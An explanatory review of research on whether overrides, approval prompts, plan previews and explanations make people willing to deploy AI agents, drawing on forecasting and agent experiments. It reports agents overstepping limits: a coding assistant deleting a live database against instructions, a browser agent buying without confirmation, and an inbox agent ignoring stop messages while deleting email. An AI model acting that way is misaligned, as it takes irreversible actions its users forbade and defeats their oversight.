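# Do visible guardrails and overrides make people willing to deploy AI agents?

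## Trust, control and the decision to deploy an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as sending email, editing files or making payments. The companies that build agents usually give them guardrails, which are limits or checks on what an agent may do, whether or not the user sees them. Many agents also have an override, a way for a person to refuse, change, stop or undo what the agent does. People who can see such controls will plausibly let an agent do more for them, but it is less clear that they should, because a control can reassure its user and still miss most mistakes.

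Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked similar questions about autopilots and factory controllers for decades. Most of the experiments that can establish cause and effect used forecasting tools, which give advice but take no action. There is less evidence on AI agents, and it comes mostly from observing how people use them and from what people say they would accept.

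### Drafting an email and sending it

Suppose a student wants a professor to clarify an assignment. A chatbot can draft the email, which the student can then correct, send or discard. An agent with access to the student's account can also send it. If the email gives the wrong deadline, the professor may receive it before the student has read it, and it can't be recalled. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that chatbots often cause harm when someone acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. The index covers 30 widely used products, each of which had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, change things outside the conversation and handle new kinds of task.

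Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, tested almost exactly this email case with 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. Each student worked through five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5. When the agent compared three internship offers and recommended one, students' average trust was 3.95 and their average desire for it to ask before acting was 2.50. When it wrote and sent an email to a professor, trust was 3.10 and the desire for it to ask first was 4.65. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the email once it was ready but still expected it to pause for review.

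These ratings are good evidence that the students wanted a say over sending. But they are self-reports about a single agent that showed no preview, and every student got the tasks in the same order. Pochampally and colleagues had no comparison group using a version that asked first, so they did not test whether a confirmation step would have restored the students' trust.

### Controls that users see and controls that work

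The user of an agent may meet several kinds of control:

- Permission limits fix in advance what the agent can reach. An agent might be able to read a mailbox and write drafts but not to send them.
- A plan preview displays the steps an agent intends to take, before it starts.
- An approval prompt asks the user to allow one action, such as a payment, before the agent carries it out.
- A stop button halts the agent in the middle of a task.
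- Undo reverses an action afterwards. It works on a renamed file and does nothing for an email that has reached its reader.
- An activity log lists what the agent has done. It prevents nothing on its own, though a user who reads it may find a mistake early enough to repair it.

Agent products differ in the controls they offer. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products, while four ran autonomously with no documented stop option. Ten gave detailed traces of the agent's actions. Three command-line agents asked for approval before editing files or running commands, while four browser agents asked only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Five products had a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live. The counts come from public documents and correspondence with developers, and Staufer and colleagues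 did not test the controls.

Whether users can see a control is separate from whether it stops the agent's mistakes. A sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that keeps an agent's errors away from the rest of the machine, may protect a user who has never heard of it. Visible controls have also failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's browser agent Operator, which made a purchase without the required user confirmation.

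Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described a similar failure in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. In her account, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, this had worked well on a toy inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room, and the instruction was lost. She sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept issuing commands. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists the event as an attempt to delete her emails. The rule was visible to Yue, who had written it, but it seems to have existed only as text in the conversation, with nothing outside the model to enforce it. A permission limit that withheld the power to delete would not have depended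 on the agent retaining her instruction.

### Trust, reliability and delegation

In their 2004 *Human Factors* review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or a person, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They distinguish trust from behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only when circumstances allow, so an operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on.

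Delegation is the observed handing over of a task or decision to an AI agent. Willingness to deploy is a readiness to let an agent act, which people may state or show. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, found that trust and stated willingness overlap only partly. Their 56 participants, mostly engineering students, judged an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, on a similar future task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully. These were stated intentions, and participants did not actually hand over any work. The same person chose stronger delegation when their trust was higher than usual. Yet in 79.3% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, participants chose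 to keep control, mostly by checking the result.

Reliability, unlike trust, is a property of the agent. It is how often and how consistently the agent acts correctly. A success rate measures how often, but not how consistently. For example, two agents might both succeed 80% of the time, but the first always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth, while the second succeeds on any given task in 80% of attempts. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2q − 1)², where q is the success rate over repeated runs, and then average over the tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. A user can learn not to give the first agent the task it fails, but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way.

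Calibrated trust is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted an automated navigation system and failed to intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An override is little help to people who see no reason to use it. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, which undermined the benefits. For an AI agent, overtrust should also take account of the controls, so it means trust or delegation beyond what the agent's reliability and controls together warrant. For example, it may be sensible to hand a folder of files to a fallible agent if every change is reversible.

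Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". In many of the studies they review, trust depended on surface features of an interface that had no obvious link to what the system could do. In a survey of over 1,400 people, for example, the credibility of a website depended heavily on details such as a physical address and photographs of the organisation. A panel of permission switches might reassure people in the same way, regardless of what the switches do.

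Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Control is therefore separate from trust and can substitute for it. For example, an employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any misconduct. In the model, a person goes ahead if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive. A visible override could therefore make someone willing to deploy an agent by lowering the perceived risk, without increasing their trust. Mayer and colleagues add that strong controls could hinder the growth of trust, because people may attribute good behaviour to the controls. Someone who has only seen an agent work inside tight permission limits has little evidence of how it would behave outside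 them.

They also divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). Pochampally and colleagues find the division useful for agents because an agent may produce good output without respecting the limits of its authority. Their students' complaint about the email fits under integrity more than ability. Mayer and colleagues wrote the model for people and limit their definition to parties that seem to act of their own volition, so it applies to software only by analogy. It still gives a reason to doubt that trust questionnaires alone can show whether a control has made people more willing to deploy agents.

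### Whose willingness

A person who connects an agent to their own inbox chooses the settings, answers the prompts and suffers the consequences. In an organisation, these roles usually belong to different people. A manager or an IT department decides to deploy the agent, employees supervise it if anyone does, and customers may suffer the consequences of a mistake.

The business products in Staufer and colleagues' index follow this pattern. Staff at the deploying company set the triggers, permitted actions and guardrails in advance. Six of the 30 agents, all business products, then often ran in response to events such as an incoming email, with no human involvement during the task. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but those that start automatically can operate without it. On some business platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop them all or withdraw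 the deployment. An employee may therefore see none of the many controls the company has placed on an agent, or may see an approval prompt but have no say in whether the company keeps it.

Mayer and colleagues complained that trust research confuses levels of analysis when it doesn't specify who trusts whom. The same mistake is easy to make in studies of agent deployment. A survey of employees after a demonstration measures their willingness, not their organisation's. An organisation shows its willingness through what it buys, switches on and leaves running, and it may deploy an agent that its staff distrust.

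### An illustrative model of the decision

The choice can be set out as a small sum. The model is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no particular product. The value V of letting the agent take one action is

V = pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

where p is the chance that the action is right, B the benefit if it is, and L the loss from an error. The catch rate d is the share of the agent's mistaken actions that a control stops, and c is the cost of supervision, which the user pays every time. An error does damage only if the agent makes it (probability 1 − p) and the control misses it (probability 1 − d), hence the middle term.

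For example, an agent might answer routine email and be right 98% of the time. Each correct message saves one minute, so B = 1, and each wrong one takes an hour to fix, so L = 60. With no control, d and c are zero and V = 0.98 − 0.02 × 60 = −0.22 minutes per message. Over a thousand messages, the agent saves 980 minutes, but its 20 errors take 1,200 minutes to fix.

An approval prompt that takes three seconds to answer (c = 0.05) and stops nine errors in ten (d = 0.9) raises V to 0.98 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 60 − 0.05 = 0.81, making the agent well worth using even though it is no more reliable than before. With a three-second prompt, the break-even catch rate is 22.5%. Undo reduces L instead. If it cut the repair from an hour to ten minutes, V would be 0.78 without a prompt. A draft also has a small L, which makes it safer than a sent email.

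People decide whether to deploy an agent based on the catch rate they believe its prompts have, but the time they save depends on the real rate. A user who believes that d is 0.9 expects to save 810 minutes over a thousand messages. If that user clicks through the prompts without reading them fully and the real rate is 0.1, they lose 150 minutes. At a real rate of zero they lose 270, which is worse than having no prompts, because the prompts still take time. Someone who believes that d is 0.1 when it is really 0.9 will turn down an agent that would have saved them 810 minutes. Making a control more visible affects the rate people believe in. Learning the real rate requires measuring it while the agent is making mistakes, under conditions like those of actual use. Yue's instruction worked on a toy inbox, but that test did not reproduce those conditions.

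L can also mislead, because it is an average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Suppose that of every hundred errors, 99 waste 10 minutes each and one wastes 5,010. The average is still 60 minutes. A prompt that stops 90 of the minor errors but misses the serious one has a catch rate of 90% by count, but it prevents only 15% of the loss, and V is −0.09. The user may see dozens of minor errors before the serious one and conclude that L is about 10 minutes.

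The model also does not account for correct actions that a control, or a person using it, wrongly blocks. If the approval prompt led the user to refuse one correct email in ten, the value in the worked example would drop from 0.81 to about 0.71, before counting any harm from the unsent emails.

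## Letting people override the system: what the experiments found

Researchers can test whether a control makes people more willing to use a system by randomly assigning who gets the control and comparing the choices of people with and without it. In the best-known experiments of this kind, people decided whether to stake a cash bonus on a statistical model's predictions, and only some of them could change those predictions.

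The experiments grew out of work on algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms that forecast better than people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they tested whether letting people alter the algorithm's forecasts would reduce this reluctance.

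### The test-score experiments

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They also learned that analysts had built a model from the same facts, and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. An average error of up to 5 percentiles earned a $5 bonus. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles, and an average error above 25 earned nothing. An average error equal to the model's earned $2.

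Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

- In "can't-change", people chose between using the model's forecasts for all 20 students and using only their own. Just 32% chose the model.
- In "adjust-by-10", people who chose the model could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it.
- In "change-10", people who chose the model could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it.
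- In "use-freely", everyone saw the model's forecasts and could follow or ignore them. They never had to choose between the model and themselves, so this condition has no percentage to compare.

Study 2 repeated the task with 816 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and varied the size of the permitted change. When no changes were allowed, 47% chose the model. With limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Reducing the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model.

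People in both studies chose before trying the model. In Study 3, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 online participants make 10 forecasts with the model, learn how well they had done, and then pick a procedure for 10 more. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unaltered, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the procedure than those who couldn't, and about equally satisfied with or without a limit. They were only slightly more confident that the procedure had performed well, and that difference was not statistically significant.

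For the second round, 30% of the people who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use them without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use them unchanged. So an override may lead people to delegate more fully later. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that the difference could also arise because people in the model-only group made no forecasts of their own in the first round, and so got no feedback on how poor those forecasts would have been.

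### Later tests of the same idea

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task and added explanations. They preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting the data. Their 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, for a bonus of up to £5. Average demand was 190 bikes, and the model's predictions were off by about 80 bikes.

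The experiment had six conditions, combining three levels of adjustability with two of transparency. Depending on the condition, participants could only accept or reject the model's predictions, could adjust them by up to 50 bikes, or could change them freely. At each level, some participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions, and the others saw nothing about how the model worked.

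Of the 88 people who could shift the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 65 (73.9%) chose to use the model, compared with 47 of the 92 (51.1%) who could not change them. If being able to adjust the predictions had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand (p = .003). The comparison covers only these 180 people because those who could change the predictions freely did not choose whether to use the model.

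The graphs made little difference to whether people chose to use the model: 63.9% of those who saw them did, compared with 60.2% of those who did not (p = .724). The graphs also did not noticeably change the effect of adjustability on accuracy. But this is weak evidence that transparency doesn't matter. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the two shares runs from a drop of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, and the graphs described its general behaviour but not its reasons for any single prediction. Bohlen and colleagues did not measure whether anyone studied the graphs.

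In another replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared two kinds of control. Outcome control gives people a say in how a model's prediction enters the final decision, and process control gives them a say in how developers train the model. Cheng and Chouldechova report difficulties in reproducing the finding that outcome control reduces aversion, and their results from the recruitment sites Mechanical Turk and Prolific only partly confirmed it. Process control reduced aversion when people chose the training algorithm but not when they changed the model's inputs. Giving people both kinds of control worked no better than giving them one.

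Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a smaller effect of control. They used the test-score task with 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, but had them choose between a model and another person rather than between a model and their own judgement. Participants knew that the model and the other person were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the forecast as it was, and this rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it without limit.

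The table shows the share of people who chose the named forecasting source or, for Sele and Chugunova, the share of choices that went to it. It includes a supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues with 2,014 participants. The imperfect forecasts in that experiment came from either a model or an earlier participant with no expertise.

| Experiment | Forecasts fixed | Forecasts adjustable |
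|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1, model | 32% | 73–76% |
| Study 2, model | 47% | 68–71% |
| Supplementary study, model | 46% | 69% |
| Supplementary study, another person | 21% | 41% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, model | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova, model over a person | 66% | 73% |

In studies where the alternative was their own judgement, roughly seven in ten people chose an adjustable model, usually a little over 20 percentage points more than chose a fixed one. Study 1 stands out mainly because so few people accepted the fixed model. The smaller gain in Zurich makes sense because the person's forecasts became adjustable along with the model's. The supplementary study suggests that the wish for control isn't specific to machines, since being able to make changes raised the use of another person's forecasts about as much as the use of the model's.

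### Control over money and dates

Forecasting experiments can't show how much people would give up for control, because they didn't have to give up anything to use the adjustable model. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) made people weigh control against results. They ran three conjoint experiments, each with about 210 participants. In a conjoint experiment, people compare options described by several attributes, which researchers vary at random to see which ones affect the choice.

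In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each might give them the final say, or might decide for them and take the money from their bank account automatically. Each might promise a return of 3% or 21%. People rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Giving the algorithm's users the final say raised the average rating from 3.49 to 3.99, a much smaller effect than raising the algorithm's promised return, which increased the average from 2.57 to 4.97.

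The second experiment used real payments. Participants received £1 to invest, and those who picked an option with control then saw one button to buy and another to abort, much like an approval prompt. Control had no significant effect on preference, while the promised return still had a large one. This doesn't establish that control stops mattering once money is real, because the stake was small and the experiment may have had too few participants. Schaap and colleagues had planned for enough to detect medium-sized effects, but the effect of control had already been small in the first experiment.

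The result was very different for dating. When people imagined a service picking someone for them to meet, having a final say over the algorithm's choice raised the average preference from 2.66 to 4.36. Increasing the algorithm's accuracy from 75% to 95% raised it from 2.89 to 4.19, so control mattered at least as much as performance. This was again a stated preference about an imagined service. Still, there is little reason to expect control to have the same effect on every kind of task. People can compare investments by their returns, but a dating service with a high accuracy score may still suggest someone its user doesn't want to meet.

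### Corrections or the feeling of control

Dietvorst and colleagues began with the idea that people want an override so that they can correct mistakes. People believe an algorithm is bound to err, so they should be more willing to use it if they can step in when it seems wrong. If so, they should value an override more when it allows larger corrections.

Study 2 fits that account badly. A person with a limit of 2 percentiles could at best reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles to 15.5, and the study paid 20 cents for either error. A person with a limit of 10 could in principle have earned up to 40 cents. Yet the two groups chose the model at nearly the same rate. People also didn't use all the control they had. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of 5.00 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.61 when it was 5 and 1.33 when it was 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude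 that people wanted some control over the outcome but did not necessarily want more.

Study 2 shows that a small amount of control was enough to produce most of the gain in this task, but not that people are indifferent to how much control they have. Each participant saw only one limit, so people may have read either 2 or 10 percentiles as "some room to adjust", and they might have cared about the difference if they had seen both. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that a limit of 1 percentile might have put people off and a limit of 20 might have attracted more of them. A modest effect is also consistent with the data. With about 208 people in each group, the difference between 71% and 68% has a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points below zero to 12 above.

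A second explanation is an illusion of control, the belief that you have more influence over an outcome than you do. Being able to change a forecast may feel reassuring even if the changes achieve nothing. Sele and Chugunova's results are consistent with this: people who could adjust the forecasts reported more confidence in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, against 41), but their predictions were slightly less accurate. The satisfaction ratings in Study 3 also fit, since people liked a limited power to adjust about as much as an unlimited one.

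Cheng and Chouldechova's findings are harder to explain. People who choose a training algorithm can't correct individual forecasts, so the benefit of that choice doesn't come from catching errors as they appear. Feeling involved doesn't seem to be enough either, because changing the inputs didn't help. People may have thought their choice of algorithm would produce a better model, which would be a way of correcting errors in advance.

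None of these experiments included a sham control, meaning an adjustment people could make that had no effect on the outcome. Comparing a sham control, a working one and none would better separate the two explanations. For test scores, the evidence supports the feeling of control more than the power to correct. The dating result suggests a further motive that involves no illusion. People may want the final say when only they know what a good outcome is, as with many tasks they give AI agents. The student in the earlier example knows which deadline the email should mention, and the agent may not.

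### Did the adjustments improve accuracy?

People who could adjust the model's predictions forecast better than people who could not, mostly because more of them used the model. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment, the average error was 128.3 bikes for people who could not change the predictions, 109.5 for those who could change them by up to 50, and 100.0 for those who could change them freely. The model's own error was about 80, so all three groups did worse on average than they would have by copying it.

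Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions. Evidently, some people can improve on a model's predictions when they can see them.

Comparing people who all had to use the model isolates the effect of the adjustments. In the first round of Study 3, those who could adjust the model's forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to accept them. People who could adjust the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles did about as well as the model alone. Sele and Chugunova found a similar increase in error when people could adjust without limit, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, against 17.4 for people who could not adjust.

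Participants also failed to focus their adjustments on the worst forecasts. Sele and Chugunova counted a forecast as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Participants adjusted 60% of those forecasts and 64% of the more accurate ones. When they did adjust, they moved the forecasts with large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. An override used this way would be poor at catching serious errors, however often people used it. Participants had the same facts as the model and received no feedback, so they had little basis for identifying which forecasts were badly wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues note that larger adjustments can improve accuracy when the forecaster knows something the algorithm doesn't.

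An override that makes forecasts slightly worse can still be worthwhile if it persuades enough people to use a good model. Suppose, borrowing averages from the second round of Study 3, that the model is off by 18.2 percentiles and unaided people are off by 24.5. If 47% of people use a fixed model, as in Study 2, the average error across everyone is

0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5.

If an override raises use to 70%, the average error stays below 21.5 as long as the adjusted forecasts are off by less than about 20.3. People who chose the 10-percentile limit in Study 3 were off by 17.9, and those who chose unlimited changes were off by 20.25. On these figures, a limited override clearly reduces the average error, while an unlimited one barely reduces it. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines two studies and uses averages from people who had picked their own procedure.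 But in Study 3's randomised comparison, people whose options included the limited override also made smaller errors in the second round than people whose options included the unlimited one.

### From forecasts to actions

All of this forecasting evidence concerns numbers that a person can take time to edit before anything depends on them. An agent's action may be over before anyone reacts, and some actions, such as deleting data, are hard to undo, as *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) notes. Adjusting a forecast is most like editing an agent's draft. We can learn much less from the forecasting evidence about a stop button, which works only if the user notices the mistake in time.

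The experiments also leave out the effort of supervising a model. In Studies 1 and 2, people who chose the model still entered a forecast for every student, so overriding it took no extra effort.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned whether people could stop or reverse an agent mid-task. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a bargaining experiment in which 243 participants, in groups of three, traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They played three games in random order, each with a different form of help from the same language model. An "Advisor" proposed trades that the player could accept, change or ignore, a "Coach" commented on the player's own proposals, and a "Delegate" acted for the player without asking. On every turn, players could also ignore the help and act for themselves.

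44% of players preferred the Advisor and only 19% the Delegate. But groups earned significantly more than they did without AI only when they had the Delegate. Players with the Advisor or Coach often changed or ignored the model's proposals, which were better than the players' own in all three games. Like the forecasters, they preferred to keep control, and they lost some of the benefit by overriding the model.

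This experiment doesn't quite answer whether an override makes people more willing to let an agent act. The Advisor left every action to the player, so Zhu and colleagues varied who acted as well as how much control the player had. A closer test would compare two versions of the Delegate, one with a way to cancel its trades and one without. The result also comes from one stylised game in which the model traded better than people do. Overriding a less capable agent might have raised earnings.

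Other recent studies of systems that act have mostly measured people's opinions of them. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared several levels of autonomy, including one that depended on the risk involved. Heavy personalisation that ignored users' privacy preferences lowered their trust in the agent and their willingness to use it, but risk-dependent autonomy reduced this effect. The result is encouraging for designers who want an agent to hold back when the stakes are high, but it concerns the agent's response to privacy risks more than a user's power to stop it.

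In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), 27 people rated three versions of an automated medication aid. One version scored 3.14 for autonomy and control, well below the 3.86 and 4.01 of the other two, and participants responded best to automation they could understand and reverse. People express a similar wish for a final say in surveys such as *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), in which 289 US adults described the tasks they would hand over. Such answers make it plausible that an override would increase the use of agents, but don't show how many people would actually hand over a task because of it.

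Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise that designers could test, in which the agent acts by default but gives the user a short "veto window" in which to cancel. Players who preferred the Advisor could keep a say without losing most of the gains if they accepted such an agent and seldom cancelled its trades. The gains would probably shrink again if they vetoed trades as freely as they had edited the Advisor's proposals.

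## Showing explanations and plans: effects on trust and use

The ability to cancel an agent's actions is useful only if the user can tell which ones to cancel. An interface can help by showing why the system reached a result, what the agent will do next, or an estimate of how likely the system is to be right. The evidence on these displays again comes mostly from randomised experiments with systems that gave advice.

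### What each display lets a user check

Suppose an agent is about to email a professor to ask for more time on an essay due on Friday.

An explanation gives the reasons for a result. If the agent says it wrote "Friday" because the syllabus gives that date, the student can check the syllabus. But some explanations don't point to a source the user can open, and the reasons a language model gives may not match how it arrived at its answer.

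If a student asks an agent to email a professor, the plan preview might list four steps: find the professor's address, write the message, attach the unfinished essay and send. The student can compare these steps with the request and may notice that they didn't want the essay attached. The preview can't show whether the agent will pick the right address.

A confidence score is hard to check on a single email, because the address is simply right or wrong. Checking the score requires many cases, since about nine in ten of the actions an agent rates as 90% certain should be correct. Developers can test this, but one user rarely can. A user can still treat a low score as a reason to look harder, provided the scores track accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a language model for two of their tasks, and its scores were unreliable until they corrected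 them against known answers.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice when an AI system was wrong. In early experiments, people did make better decisions with explanations, but possibly only because they agreed with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that the AI was more accurate than the people in almost all of these experiments, so agreeing with it more often would have improved people's results even if the explanations didn't help them tell which advice was wrong. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%.

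Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers and had an AI about as accurate as the workers assist them. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text from the review or a short argument for an answer.

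On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so losses on bad advice offset the gains on good advice. Explanations that a researcher picked by hand did no better than those from software. Everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the experiment didn't measure how much the confidence score itself contributed.

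One possible reason is that people don't study explanations closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. In the simple versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The other versions used what the researchers call cognitive forcing: people had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

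When the AI was wrong, people using the simple versions chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and found the right one 8% of the time. People using the forcing versions chose the suggested ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. On the same meals, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Thinking first therefore reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. Across all the meals, both kinds of AI help raised accuracy, from 42% to 56% or 57%.

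Every version with AI included an explanation, so these results show the benefit of thinking first, not of explanations. They also suggest that explanations fail when people don't check them. The AI's errors came from overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the picture could have seen that one was missing, but few people did. One of the simple versions also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but this made no significant difference.

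Cognitive forcing has drawbacks. People rated the forcing versions as more complex, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings might well pick one that leaves users more likely to follow wrong advice. The more a participant trusted the AI, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. Forcing also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, raising the share who solved the whole task despite wrong advice from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

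### Trusting a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an agent that carried out tasks instead of giving advice, though only in a simulation. The 248 online participants used it for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit-card bill and booking flights. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model far weaker than today's. The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into one action.

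The experiment randomly assigned people to four groups by varying their involvement in both planning and execution. During planning, people either had to accept the plan or could add, delete, rewrite and split its steps. During execution, the agent either ran by itself or proposed one action at a time, which people could approve, give feedback on or replace with a different one. At each stage, He and colleagues asked whether people trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome.

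Neither kind of involvement significantly changed people's scores on a trust questionnaire. Involvement also didn't improve calibration, which He and colleagues measured at the planning stage as the share of cases in which people trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. That share was 50% or 51% in all four groups. Involvement made the work more demanding. People who could edit the plan were less confident in it, and people who approved actions were less confident in the execution.

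The table shows how often people who could not edit the plan trusted it and how often each group got a correct result. The trust rates follow from the calibration scores. The table gives a range where the two groups that could not edit the plan differed.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct: fully automatic | Correct: approve actions | Correct: edit plan | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
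| Currency exchange | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Sound | 94–97% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 84–87% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the sound ones. The clearest case is the currency task, which called for two trades, buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars. The plan put both into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a trade unless someone edited the plan. Most people still trusted this plan. Approving the actions one by one didn't help, because people could not add a step once the agent had started. A tutorial had taught the people who could edit plans how to split a step, but few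 of them got a correct result.

The plan was convincing because it was orderly and mentioned everything in the request. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Users could see the flaw only if they remembered how the agent turned steps into actions.

The other two flawed plans are weaker evidence of overtrust. He and colleagues counted trust as mistaken whenever expert raters had given a plan less than full marks. Yet the credit-card plan led to the correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so many of the people who trusted it were right about the outcome. The trip plan received full marks but led to the correct result only 6% of the time, because the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request.

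People who approved each action could catch that mistake. Approval raised the share of correct trips from 3–6% to 22–23%, which implies that users caught and corrected roughly one error in five. Overall, ratings of plan quality were almost uncorrelated with trust in the plan (0.06) and somewhat more correlated with trust in the execution (0.26).

Editing could also make a sound plan worse. In the alarm task, 89–95% of results were correct among people who had to accept the plan, compared with 75–82% among those who could change it. Across all six tasks, the four groups' results were 47–56% correct, and the differences between groups were not significant.

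Current agents would probably complete more of these tasks, so the success rates are out of date. Flaws in a well-written plan may still be as hard to spot, since better models also write more convincing plans. The study did not compare people who saw a plan with people who saw none, and nobody could decline to use the agent, so the results don't show whether a plan preview makes people more willing to deploy an agent.

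### Explaining a plan or revising it

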